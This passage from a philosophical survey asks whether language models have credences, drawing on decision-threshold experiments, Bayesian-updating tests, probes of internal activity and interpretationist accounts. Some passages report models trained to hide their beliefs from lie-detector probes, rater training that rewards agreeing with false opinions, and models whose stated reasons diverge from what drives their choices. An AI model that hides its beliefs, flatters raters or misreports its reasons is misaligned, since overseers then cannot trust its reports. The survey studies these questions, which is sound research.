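When the tables had at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no regret at any threshold if they reasoned before answering. With five features, GPT-5.5's regret averaged about 2% of the penalty for the worse mistake, and most of it was belief loss. This may not have been an error, because the correct probability depended only on how many features were present, a rule that wasn't in the prompt. When Sun and colleagues instead took the correct probability to be the frequency of positive outcomes among past cases with exactly the same features, GPT-5.5's regret fell to almost zero.

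With reasoning, GPT-5.5 also made the decision implied by its reported probability 98.4% of the time, and 100% of the time when it received that probability instead of the table. The few mismatches therefore probably arose because the model formed slightly different estimates in separate conversations. Without reasoning, it made the implied decision 87.0% of the time, and supplying the probability raised this only to 87.7%, which suggests that it had difficulty applying the costs.

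These results are stronger evidence about numerical values than the diagnosis tests, but they come from an easier task. When a table has no features, the model only has to calculate the proportion of positive outcomes. It could do this again in each conversation and follow the stated costs, so the agreement might show reliable arithmetic rather than a lasting opinion about the case.

### Training reports and decisions separately

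Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to test whether more accurate reports would lead to better decisions. In one task, the model estimated the probability of severe hail from a weather description and decided whether to issue a warning. Rewarding only accurate reports reduced belief loss by 0.125, on a scale where 1 is the loss from the worse mistake, but it reduced total regret by only 0.024 when the model made its decisions in separate conversations. Rewarding only good decisions reduced total regret by 0.184 and belief loss by 0.020.

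So in this model, the reported probability and whatever guided the decisions could change largely independently. Training a model to give well-calibrated probabilities may produce accurate forecasts that have little influence on what the model does.

Whether the model could see its report made a large difference. After training on reports alone, total regret fell by 0.111 when the model made its decision in the same conversation as its report. Sun and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for accurate reports and for decisions that matched them within a conversation. This reduced total regret by 0.122 when the report was visible but by only 0.008 when it was not, so the model had learned to act on a visible number without using the same estimate elsewhere. Rewarding accurate reports and good decisions in separate conversations worked better, reducing total regret by 0.159 even when the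 model couldn't see its report. But reports and decisions can both improve without agreeing more often, as on the hail task, where decisions matched the reported probabilities about as often as before training.

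## Checking for the functional role of a credence

Comparing reported probabilities with decisions tests only part of what a credence does. A person's credence also changes when she gets evidence, and it affects how confident she is of other things. Functional-role accounts consider all of these connections. On one version, state functionalism, someone has a credence of 0.8 in a proposition if she is in a state with the typical causes and effects of that credence. The state could be a pattern of activity in a brain or in a computer, so the account leaves open whether language models have credences.

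### What a credence of 0.8 does

Suppose a delivery agent has a credence of 0.5 that a bridge on its route is closed, and then receives a traffic report saying that it is. The agent's credence should be connected to four things:

- Evidence. If the agent considers the report four times as likely when the bridge is closed as when it is open, its credence should rise to 0.8. A language model would have to show changes in the right direction and of roughly the right size.
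- Other credences. Suppose the agent is 90% confident of being late if the bridge is closed and 20% confident if it is open. The report should then raise its credence that it will be late from 0.55 to 0.76. A model would have to revise its answers to related questions that the evidence doesn't mention.
- Action, together with desires. If a closed bridge costs an hour and a detour costs 20 minutes, an agent that wants to save time should take the detour, because it expects to lose 48 minutes at the bridge. An agent with the task of photographing the closure should drive to the bridge. A model would have to make the choices that the same credence predicts under different goals.
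- Reports. An honest agent should say that the bridge is probably closed, but one that wants to delay a rival might say that it is open. A model's reports would have to follow the state whenever the model aims to inform.

The sizes of these effects distinguish a credence of 0.8 from one of 0.7. At 0.8, the agent should accept a detour of up to 48 minutes, and at 0.7 only up to 42.

How a model's reports respond to evidence can also reveal an error that its decisions may not. A model that always reports the square of its credence can pass Yamin and colleagues' decision test. In the bridge example, its reports would rise from 0.25 to 0.64. That multiplies the odds (the probability that the bridge is closed divided by the probability that it is open) by about 5.3 instead of 4. A researcher who knew how strong the model took the evidence to be could notice the difference, provided that the model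 updates correctly.

State functionalism requires a single state to have these connections. If one mechanism produced a model's reports and an unrelated one determined its actions, neither would have the full role, even if both gave sensible results. In Sun and colleagues' hail experiment, training changed reports and decisions largely independently, which is evidence against a single state with this role in the small model they used.

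### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes criteria for deciding whether a pattern of activity inside a model counts as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs, such as paying people for accurate forecasts, work poorly for models. They also considered models' behavior too limited to reveal stable beliefs, though that is less true of current agents, which write and run code and design experiments. But researchers can do things with a model that they can't do with a human subject. They can read every number in its network, change any of them and see what happens, and start each conversation without any memory of the last.

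Their criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can satisfy each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the representation should usually be right about things the model is in a position to know. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where an interpreter starts with topics like whether it is raining rather than monetary policy. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled claims, and many of these are also widely accepted and easy to check online, so a representation of what people commonly accept could pass the test.

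Coherence requires the representation to roughly obey the probability axioms, extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. Coherence is too weak by itself because a description of an imaginary world can be as coherent as a description of the real one.

Uniformity means that the same representation should work across subjects, such as cities and plants, so that researchers can use it on questions whose answers they don't know. But a model might also represent whether a noun is plural in a uniform way, and that is not a belief about whether a sentence is true. Uniformity is also not obviously part of a credence's functional role, since a model could store its beliefs about cities and plants differently and still update and act on both correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs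 in some sense, though without one belief-like representation that covers both subjects.

The use criterion says that a representation should help determine the model's output in a way appropriate to belief. Suppose a model recommends a $50 record player over a $75 one to someone who wants to save money. A researcher then changes the activity that seems to represent "75 is bigger than 50" so that it represents the claim as false. If the model now recommends the $75 player as the cheaper one, it was probably using that representation. But models also use many representations that are not beliefs, such as the one for plural nouns, which helps them choose between "is" and "are". The appropriate effect also depends on the model's goal, since an honest model and a deceptive one would give opposite answers based on the same true belief.

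The criteria are stronger together. For example, the representation of plural nouns may be uniform and useful, but it doesn't separate true sentences from false ones. Accuracy fits functionalism less well than the other criteria, because a model trained on systematically false text could respond properly to its evidence and still end up with false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but reasonableness is harder to test and does less to explain why models succeed. They also leave open whether a model's beliefs must change in an orderly way as it receives evidence, which is a central part of the role for a functionalist.

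### How models update on evidence

For two competing claims c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, Bayes' theorem implies

P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x) = [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)] × [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under each claim. In the bridge example, the old odds are 1 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the new odds are 4, or a probability of 0.8.

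Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, checked whether models' probabilities fit this rule. In one case, one claim was that a speaker's favorite author was William Shakespeare, the other was that it was Jane Austen, and the evidence was that the speaker preferred reading social observers. In separate runs, they measured the probability of each name with and without the evidence before it, and the probability of the evidence after each name. The expected update was the log of the likelihood ratio, and the observed update was the change in the log odds. Their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two over 6,460 combinations of claims, evidence and conversation.

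| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 |

Larger models generally did better, and the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. But every model changed its odds too little. The slope is the observed change per unit of expected change, and it would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian. With a slope of 0.457, evidence that should raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.80 would raise it only to about 0.65. The coefficient isn't lowered by this, since a model whose changes were always half the expected size would still score 1.

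Even a high coefficient would be weak evidence that a model has credences. The probabilities are for what a speaker will write next, so a model could score well by learning which authors' names tend to appear near which remarks. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may not measure anything that guides action.

Pal and colleagues used questions closer to ordinary propositions. They gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and compared the probabilities of the answers "T" and "F". They then revealed the remaining measurements and repeated the question. They also obtained each model's likelihoods for the new measurements and used Bayes' theorem to calculate what its second probability should have been. The mean squared difference between the calculated probability and the model's actual second probability was 0.06 for Llama 3.1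 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models, which corresponds to typical gaps of about 0.24 to 0.5. For every model except GPT-4o, the actual second probability predicted the diagnosis worse than both the calculated probability and the model's first answer.

The calculated probabilities are not always better. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. They measured how far each update departed from Bayes' theorem, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates and others followed a learned heuristic, but the heuristic often led to better results on later tasks. They infer from this that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong. Suppose a model treats a test result as ten times as likely in sick patients as in healthy ones, when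 it is only three times as likely. Starting from 0.5, an exact update would take the model to 0.91, whereas the correct figure is 0.75. A heuristic that makes smaller updates could bring the model closer to 0.75.

A functionalist need not require exact Bayesian updating. People also give too little weight to base rates and change their minds too slowly, and few philosophers conclude that people have no credences. But if a model's probabilities become less accurate when it gets relevant evidence, as in most of Pal and colleagues' cases, those probabilities hardly respond to evidence in the way the role requires.

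### Updating with reasoning and code

More recent experiments suggest that how well a model updates depends heavily on whether it can reason before it answers. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested updating in two games. In a version of Twenty Questions, the model tried to identify one of 40 animals by asking yes-or-no questions. To test whether the model was consistent with itself, the researchers compared its probabilities after each answer with those that Bayes' theorem gave for the model's own likelihoods. In the other game, ProteinWorld, the model ran experiments to classify an invented protein into one of eight classes. The prompt specified the starting probabilities and how the experiments worked, so each update had a correct answer.

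Without reasoning, all five tested models departed substantially from Bayes' theorem after a few experiments. By the end of each game, they assigned the right answer, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did. This gap includes the effect of the models choosing worse questions and experiments, because the ideal agent chose its own.

Reasoning improved all three models that could use it. Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions about an animal, and it matched the ideal agent in the simple version of ProteinWorld. In that version, the models that reasoned set up Bayes' theorem correctly and made errors only in arithmetic. A harder version had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, so it made up the results or used crude approximations.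 When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

Success in ProteinWorld may show only that a model can apply Bayes' theorem when the problem supplies all the numbers. A student can calculate a probability for a textbook urn without having an opinion about a real one. The animal game is better evidence because the model supplies the likelihoods itself. Functionalism allows a model to update through written reasoning or code, since it doesn't require an update to happen in a single pass through the network. A probability written in the conversation could have the right causes and effects, as long as later answers and actions depended on it.

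Such a credence might not outlast the conversation. Filbry and colleagues also asked for probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating exceeding different thresholds, and checked whether the answers allowed a Dutch book. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, almost every model broke a given rule of probability in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked about the events in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. They suggest that models can apply the rules but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. The earlier answers may simply have prompted the models to make the later ones fit, but even then the written numbers affected other probabilities as credences should.

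### Evidence from internal states

The state a functionalist is looking for might be detectable in a model's internal activity. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using the internal activity of LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on other subjects classified 81–83% of sentences about science correctly. But they got only 37–41% right when the sentences contained negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science sentences and negated sentences about companies to the training data raised their accuracy only to 53–60%.

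Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that usually goes with truth, such as being true and containing no negation. More varied training data might fix that case but not every case like it, because researchers can't label sentences whose truth is in dispute. They also argue that an accurate probe might not reveal the model's credences. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market can make good forecasts by reversing his predictions, but those forecasts are not the uncle's opinions. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested probes on 13 models trained to hide their beliefs, though the beliefs still appeared in the models' written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. The probes did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie, and Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what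 models believe.

An intervention can test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 3 27B's activity on questions where it was more and less confident, then added the difference to its activity on new questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of questions under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence. This is better evidence of use than decoding alone, but it may not isolate a credence. They defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the option to decline, so the intervention could have acted partly on the tendency to decline. A separate result avoids this problem by using GPT-4o's confidence in its answers when it had no option to decline. That confidence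 predicted whether it would decline later, and a rise of 0.1 went with a drop of about 12 percentage points in the chance of declining.

### Whether one state fills the whole role

Different numbers from the same model may fill different parts of a credence's role. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer a question and state their confidence, and later to decide whether to show the answer to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, and the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model later showed scored higher than one it withheld.

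In four models that did not reason first, confidence based on token probabilities identified correct answers better (scores of 0.62–0.80) than stated confidence did (0.51–0.68). But stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would stand by an answer than whether the answer was right. When models chose from ten verbal levels of confidence, the median difference between the score for predicting whether they would stand by an answer and the score for predicting whether it was right was 0.13, compared with 0.018 for token probabilities. Stated confidence showed a similar pattern in four reasoning models.

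Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of whether it is correct. On a functional-role account, stated confidence could also be an inaccurate credence. A driver who is wrongly confident in a route will still take it, so her confidence predicts her driving better than it predicts whether the route is right. When Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict, the remainder still predicted commitment but hardly predicted correctness. Errors in a credence would produce the same pattern. Giving the model new evidence might help distinguish the two explanations. A credence should rise or fall with the strength of the evidence for the answer, whereas a readiness to commit might also change when an instruction made the model more cautious.

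*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines models' evidence, internal activity, reports and actions in the same games. In one game, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed but hidden strategy. Probes of the models' internal activity usually estimated the hidden facts more accurately than the models did when asked. At first, changes in the probes' estimates also fit Bayes' theorem better than changes in the models' reports did. By the tenth round, however, the correlation between changes in the probes' estimates and the correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value.

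The link to action was even weaker. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to represent a different opponent, the models' choices moved toward those suited to that opponent in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. A player who used the probe's estimates to choose the best action would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. Sobotka and colleagues describe this as a gap between belief and action. But they define an internal belief as the most accurate information a simple probe can extract, and they note that philosophers may mean something else. A functionalist could reply that information with so little influence on action is not a credence.

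### Whether a belief must aim at truth

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state's causes and effects in a model are not enough to make it a belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about animals, but the snow has no beliefs about them. Representing the world is not enough either, since imagination also does that. Belief differs from imagination because its standard of correctness is truth. There is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't. If you believe it, your belief is defective because it is false, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen.

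They apply this standard to a model that has had only pretraining. The purpose of its internal states is to help predict text. A false but simple picture of the world might predict text better than a true one, and the states that made up that picture would then be working as they should. The model's states are therefore not beliefs, because truth is not their standard of correctness. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can give the states a new purpose and turn them into beliefs. A camera that connects the model to its surroundings might do the same, as might training on text that developers selected for being true.

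This argument differs from the common one that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts words. Levinstein and Herrmann reply to the common argument by saying that the goal of training doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution favored reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped their ancestors survive. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this reply, because they allow that a pretrained model might contain a true picture of the world and deny only that the picture's function is to be true.

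But the comparison with evolution also raises a problem for Hofweber and colleagues. If truth is the standard for human beliefs because true beliefs helped people survive, then it may also be the standard for some states of a pretrained model, because accurate representations helped the model predict text. They would need to explain why truth can become the purpose of a state in humans but remains only a means to an end in the model.

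Hofweber and colleagues' view also conflicts with state functionalism. They say it matters whether developers selected the training text because it was true or the text merely happened to be true. Suppose two developers train identical networks on the same encyclopedia in the same way, one because it is accurate and the other because it is free. The resulting models have the same weights and respond identically to all evidence and questions. Hofweber and colleagues hold that only the first can have beliefs, whereas a state functionalist has to treat the two alike. No test of the models' behavior or internal activity could show who is right. For the same reason, Imran and colleagues' results, which come entirely from pretrained models, give a functionalist some evidence of credences but don't help show that those models have beliefs in Hofweber and colleagues' sense.

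Hofweber and colleagues also worry that post-training may not provide the right standard. Human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If most raters think humans have exactly five senses, a model will earn higher ratings by agreeing, even if its training data contain better information. The purpose of its states might then be to match the raters' opinions. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a camera, too, shows only how things appear, and that philosophers have long raised the same doubt about human perception. An indirect connection to the truth may therefore be enough, but a rater who rewards a false answer trains the model away from the truth on that question.

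Tasks with checkable answers reduce this problem. A program that crashes fails its test regardless of what anyone thinks of it, so training on such tasks rewards something closer to truth than to opinion. But this directly supports a standard of truth only for mathematics, code and similar subjects. Whether the standard extends to claims about history or medicine may depend on whether the model uses the same internal states for them, so Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion matters more to this question than to the functional role.

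## Predicting behavior from one inferred degree of belief

An interpretationist can attribute credences to a language model without first finding an internal state with the right causes and effects. On this view, a model has a credence of 0.7 in a proposition if the account that best predicts and makes sense of its behavior includes that credence.

### Interpreting Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, such as how he moves and what light and sound reach him, but nothing about his mind. This person has to work out what Karl believes and desires, how strongly, and what his sentences mean. Lewis used the example to ask how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind, not to propose a practical method.

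His answer is that the correct interpretation is the one that best satisfies certain common-sense principles about people. Two of them matter most for credences:

- Rationalization: Karl's credences and desires should give him good reasons for his behavior. Ideally, whatever he does has the highest expected utility of his options.
- Charity: Karl should believe what he ought to believe, given his evidence. If his evidence was misleading, he should make the mistakes that we would have made in his place.

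Suppose Karl takes an umbrella to work. He may expect rain and want to stay dry, or he may expect sun and want to look eccentric. Both explanations satisfy Rationalization, but if Karl has just seen dark clouds, the first fits Charity better.

In Lewis's preferred method, the interpreter working out Karl's beliefs treats his speech like any other behavior to be explained. Under this method, a language model's answer of "75%" supports a credence of 0.75 only to the extent that this credence also makes sense of the model's other answers and choices.

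Nobody is perfectly rational, so Lewis required an interpretation to satisfy the principles only "more or less". He accepted that several imperfect interpretations might be equally good, with no fact about which is correct. Likewise, a model's credence could lie between 0.6 and 0.7 without having a more exact value.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, puts more emphasis on prediction. A cook can use a pot's physical makeup to predict what will happen if it is left on a hot burner. Most people use an alarm clock's design to predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. To predict a chess computer's moves, a player can treat it as a rational agent that knows the position and wants to win, a strategy Dennett calls the intentional stance. He holds that any system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and extensively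 is a believer. Whether a system meets this standard is an objective matter, but the only way to find out is to try the strategy.

The account may seem to make belief too common, since Dennett's examples include a thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" the room is warm enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the usual reply, which is that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains it better than treating it as a physical system or an artifact does. Anyone who understands a thermostat can predict what it will do without attributing beliefs to it. But knowing that a language model considers a patient probably ill might help a doctor predict whether it will recommend a test, while knowing that it calculates next-token probabilities from billions of weights won't.

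*AI Wellbeing* also distinguishes two forms of the account. According to pure interpretationism, a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it. Supplemented interpretationism adds background conditions.

### What interpretationism doesn't require

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the account to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). By their definition, as quoted by Smolin and Wilder, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires.

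This definition doesn't mention the system's internal workings. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note that interpretationism doesn't require a system to be conscious or to have particular internal states that correspond to its beliefs. Suppose separate mechanisms produced a model's reports and its decisions, but the reports and decisions always agreed. An interpretationist, unlike a state functionalist, could then attribute a single credence that predicted both. Lewis's version of interpretationism differs less from state functionalism, because he thought the best interpretation should identify beliefs with physical states.

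Interpretationism also requires less than Savage's theorem, which applies only to preferences that satisfy its axioms exactly. A model with a few cycles in its preferences violates those axioms, but its behavior might still be highly predictable.

Charity uses an agent's evidence to choose between credences that fit the same preferences, which representation theorems don't do. For example, the preferences of the agent testing a program for a hidden bug fit a credence of either 0.4 or 0.5 that there is a bug, depending on whether a bug changes the agent's utilities. If the agent has seen that 40% of similar programs had bugs, Charity supports attributing a credence of 0.4.

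### One hidden number for each case

Smolin and Wilder designed an experiment around the interpretationist standard. They used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, the question was whether a patient in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease. The second came from transcripts of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and the question was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, the model had to predict whether people in a social science experiment would have a higher average response under condition A than under condition B.

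They gave nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 16 separate prompts about every case:

| Type of prompt | Number | Kidney disease example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | State the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Other assessments | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or choose a range of probabilities |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
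| Stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% |
| Stated costs | 4 | Missing the disease is twice as costly as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 otherwise |

The thresholds, costs and bets match. If an agent has credence z that the patient has the disease, a bet that gains r points or loses 1 has an expected value of

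rz − (1 − z),

which is positive when z is above 1/(r + 1). Screening has the lower expected cost above the same point if missing the disease is r times as costly as screening a healthy patient. A 2-to-1 bet therefore corresponds to a threshold of one third. Smolin and Wilder also used values of 4, 9 and 19 for r, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. An agent that maximizes expected points and minimizes expected costs should make the same choice in all three versions.

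They then assumed that a model's answers about a case depend on a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, apart from independent random variation. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For a choice between two actions, the probability P of taking the first, such as screening the patient, follows

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0.

Because β must be positive, the model becomes more likely to screen as z rises. A larger β makes the change more abrupt, and α helps set the point at which both actions are equally likely. If that point is one third and β = 3, the model screens 11% of the time when z is 0.2 and 89% when z is 0.5. With β = 1, the figures are 33% and 67%. Smolin and Wilder assumed that the numerical probabilities the model reports vary around z, which puts z on the probability scale.

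They estimated these curves separately for each model and domain, setting aside a fifth of the cases for testing. In each test case, they inferred z from the three assessments and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the assessments.

The test requires simple curves because, with no limit on their shape, one number could encode any pattern of answers. In a blog post, Wilder points out that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that any behavior fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences.

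### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder measured success by concordance, the chance that the predictions put two cases in the right order. For example, the predicted probability of screening should be higher for a patient the model screens than for one it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower.

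Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's answers might reflect several attitudes, such as an estimate of the risk and a general tendency toward caution. They added a second hidden number and, separately, allowed more flexible curves. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

They also left out one type of prompt when fitting the curves, then predicted the answers to it. For example, they could fit the curves to decisions with stated thresholds and costs, then predict bets. In other tests, they left out a whole domain, or both a domain and a type of prompt. The predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest models but became much worse for weaker ones. Success on omitted prompts is better evidence for the interpretationist than success on familiar ones, because we expect a belief about a patient to help predict what someone will do in a new situation.

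For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers. They measured performance as concordance minus 0.5, so if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. Weaker models' stated probabilities were less informative.

The matched prompts show whether the numbers also have the right size. Smolin and Wilder calculated each model's switching point, the value of z at which it was equally likely to act or not, and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. Weaker models' switching points often differed between equivalent prompts, and many of these models needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was described in other terms. Risk aversion could explain this, as it can for human bettors. The strongest model's switching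 points were closest to the thresholds in the prompts, and its framing effects largely disappeared.

This helps to detect consistent distortions in a model's reports. Suppose a model squared its credence when reporting it but not when acting on it. With a decision threshold of one third, it would act once its reports reached about 0.11. But every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, so a strong model could write down an estimate and compare it with the threshold. The same distortion would then affect both its reports and its decisions.

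The evidence is also limited because none of the stated thresholds was above one third. A model should make the same choice in all 12 matched decisions whether its credence is 0.6 or 0.9, so the evidence about high credences comes mostly from the assessments and the plain decision. The prompts also supplied the payoffs for most of the decisions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein found the evidence inconclusive on whether models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. Smolin and Wilder's results give better evidence for interpreting a model's beliefs than its desires.

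### Predictable choices with unreliable reasons

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) start from a related view, superficialism, which holds that belief depends on stable patterns in outward behavior rather than on a system's architecture. They asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four features, such as efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on every feature. They tested GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without reasoning.

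Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight a model gave to each feature from its choices in 400 problems. These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices in 100 new problems. But models named the feature with the most weight as the most important only 61% of the time. The rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5 nano without reasoning, on problems about software, to 85% for GPT-5 mini with reasoning, on problems about policies. When they replaced one feature of the drugs with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models almost never named the irrelevant feature.

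The mismatch may be smaller than it looks. Freedman and Toni identified the main feature as the one that best supported the *predicted* choice. When that prediction was wrong, a model that named a feature in favor of its actual choice could not match the main feature. If models always named a feature in favor of their actual choice, they would match the main feature in about 76% of correctly predicted choices. Some of the remaining mismatches could come from near ties between two features.

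The weights measure how much each feature matters to a choice, so they are not credences. But the prompts gave the models a goal, such as improving patients' outcomes over five years, so a large weight on efficacy could reflect a belief that efficacy contributes most to that goal. Together with Smolin and Wilder's results, the study suggests that an interpreter may be able to trust a model's statements of how likely something is more than its explanations of its choices.

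### Whether the model or the conversation has the credence

Smolin and Wilder ran each of their 16 prompts in a separate conversation, so the hidden number summarizes what a model's runs had in common. To see how much the runs differed, they asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about 30 cases from each domain, without asking for a number. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case, then continued each one five times with a request for a probability.

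The reasoning that a model had already written explained about half the variance in its probabilities for the same case. For example, if the probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of 0.10, the averages for different pieces of reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, and so would the probabilities that followed the same piece. In a further test, the probabilities given after a piece of reasoning usually predicted the decisions that followed that same reasoning better than probabilities given after different reasoning did, though the latter still had some predictive value.

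So the credence may have more than one possible holder. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) discusses four candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers: the model, a copy running on particular hardware, a virtual instance and a conversation thread. A copy on particular hardware is a poor candidate for a chatbot, because a company can process successive messages in one conversation on different machines. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we interact with virtual entities tied to conversation-based threads of memory.

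Smolin and Wilder's results give some support to this view. Two runs of a model that reason differently might put a patient's risk at 0.2 and 0.5. If both credences belonged to the model, it would have two credences in the same proposition at once, but there is no conflict if each belongs to its own conversation. The similarity between runs doesn't require a believer beyond the individual conversations either, since two doctors who trained together may reach similar diagnoses without sharing a mind.

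But the model still matters to how we interpret a run. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compares people to mass-produced calculators. If a hardware state normally means that a calculator has a certain number in memory, it means the same in a defective calculator that doesn't use the state properly. Lewis concludes that Karl's beliefs depend on both the state he is in and the best way to interpret his kind. Similarly, the right way to interpret an internal state could depend on the model, and each conversation could have its own credences because it is in a different state. Smolin and Wilder's method has a similar structure, since its curves belong to the model and its hidden number can change with the reasoning.

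Wilder raises a harder case, in which prompts make a model adopt personas that act in ways no single set of beliefs could explain. The model might be a platform that simulates several agents, or it might be one agent with incoherent beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's experiment doesn't show which is right, because it varied only the reasoning. It also used just two models, neither among the strongest in the study, and different runs of a stronger model might agree more closely.

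Asking the same model in a new conversation may therefore be a poor way to learn the credence of an agent in the middle of a long task. Asking within the task could affect what the agent does, since Yamin and colleagues found that giving models their own reported probabilities changed the models' decisions. Smolin and Wilder's branching method suggests a way to avoid both problems by copying the conversation, asking the copy and letting the original continue.

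### As-if belief and quasi-belief

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs, because the results would show only that models behave *as if* they had them. Both sides can accept that models have what Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behavior can be interpreted as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. By his definition, Smolin and Wilder's results are good evidence that the strongest models have something like quasi-credences in the cases they tested.

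A skeptic might want more than accurate prediction from one number, because a spreadsheet can meet that standard. Suppose it calculates each patient's risk of kidney disease from a formula, displays the result and compares it with each threshold. One number per patient would predict all its outputs perfectly. An interpretationist can reply, as Dennett might about the thermostat, that the formula already predicts everything the spreadsheet does. The interpretationist must then explain why people would still have beliefs even if neuroscientists could predict their behavior. The difference seems to be that beliefs describe a person's behavior far more simply than her neurons do, whereas the spreadsheet's formula is already simple. Language models are more like people in this respect, though Smolin and Wilder's prompts cover only a small part of what a believer does.

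Goldstein also rejects the contrast between as-if beliefs and real ones. In a comment on a post by the blogger pauldfr, he compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology, and which nobody considers only as-if objects. Likewise, beliefs and desires exist if they are part of the best theory of behavior, and Goldstein thinks that such a theory doesn't need structured internal representations. He and Lederman call this view "objective interpretationism".

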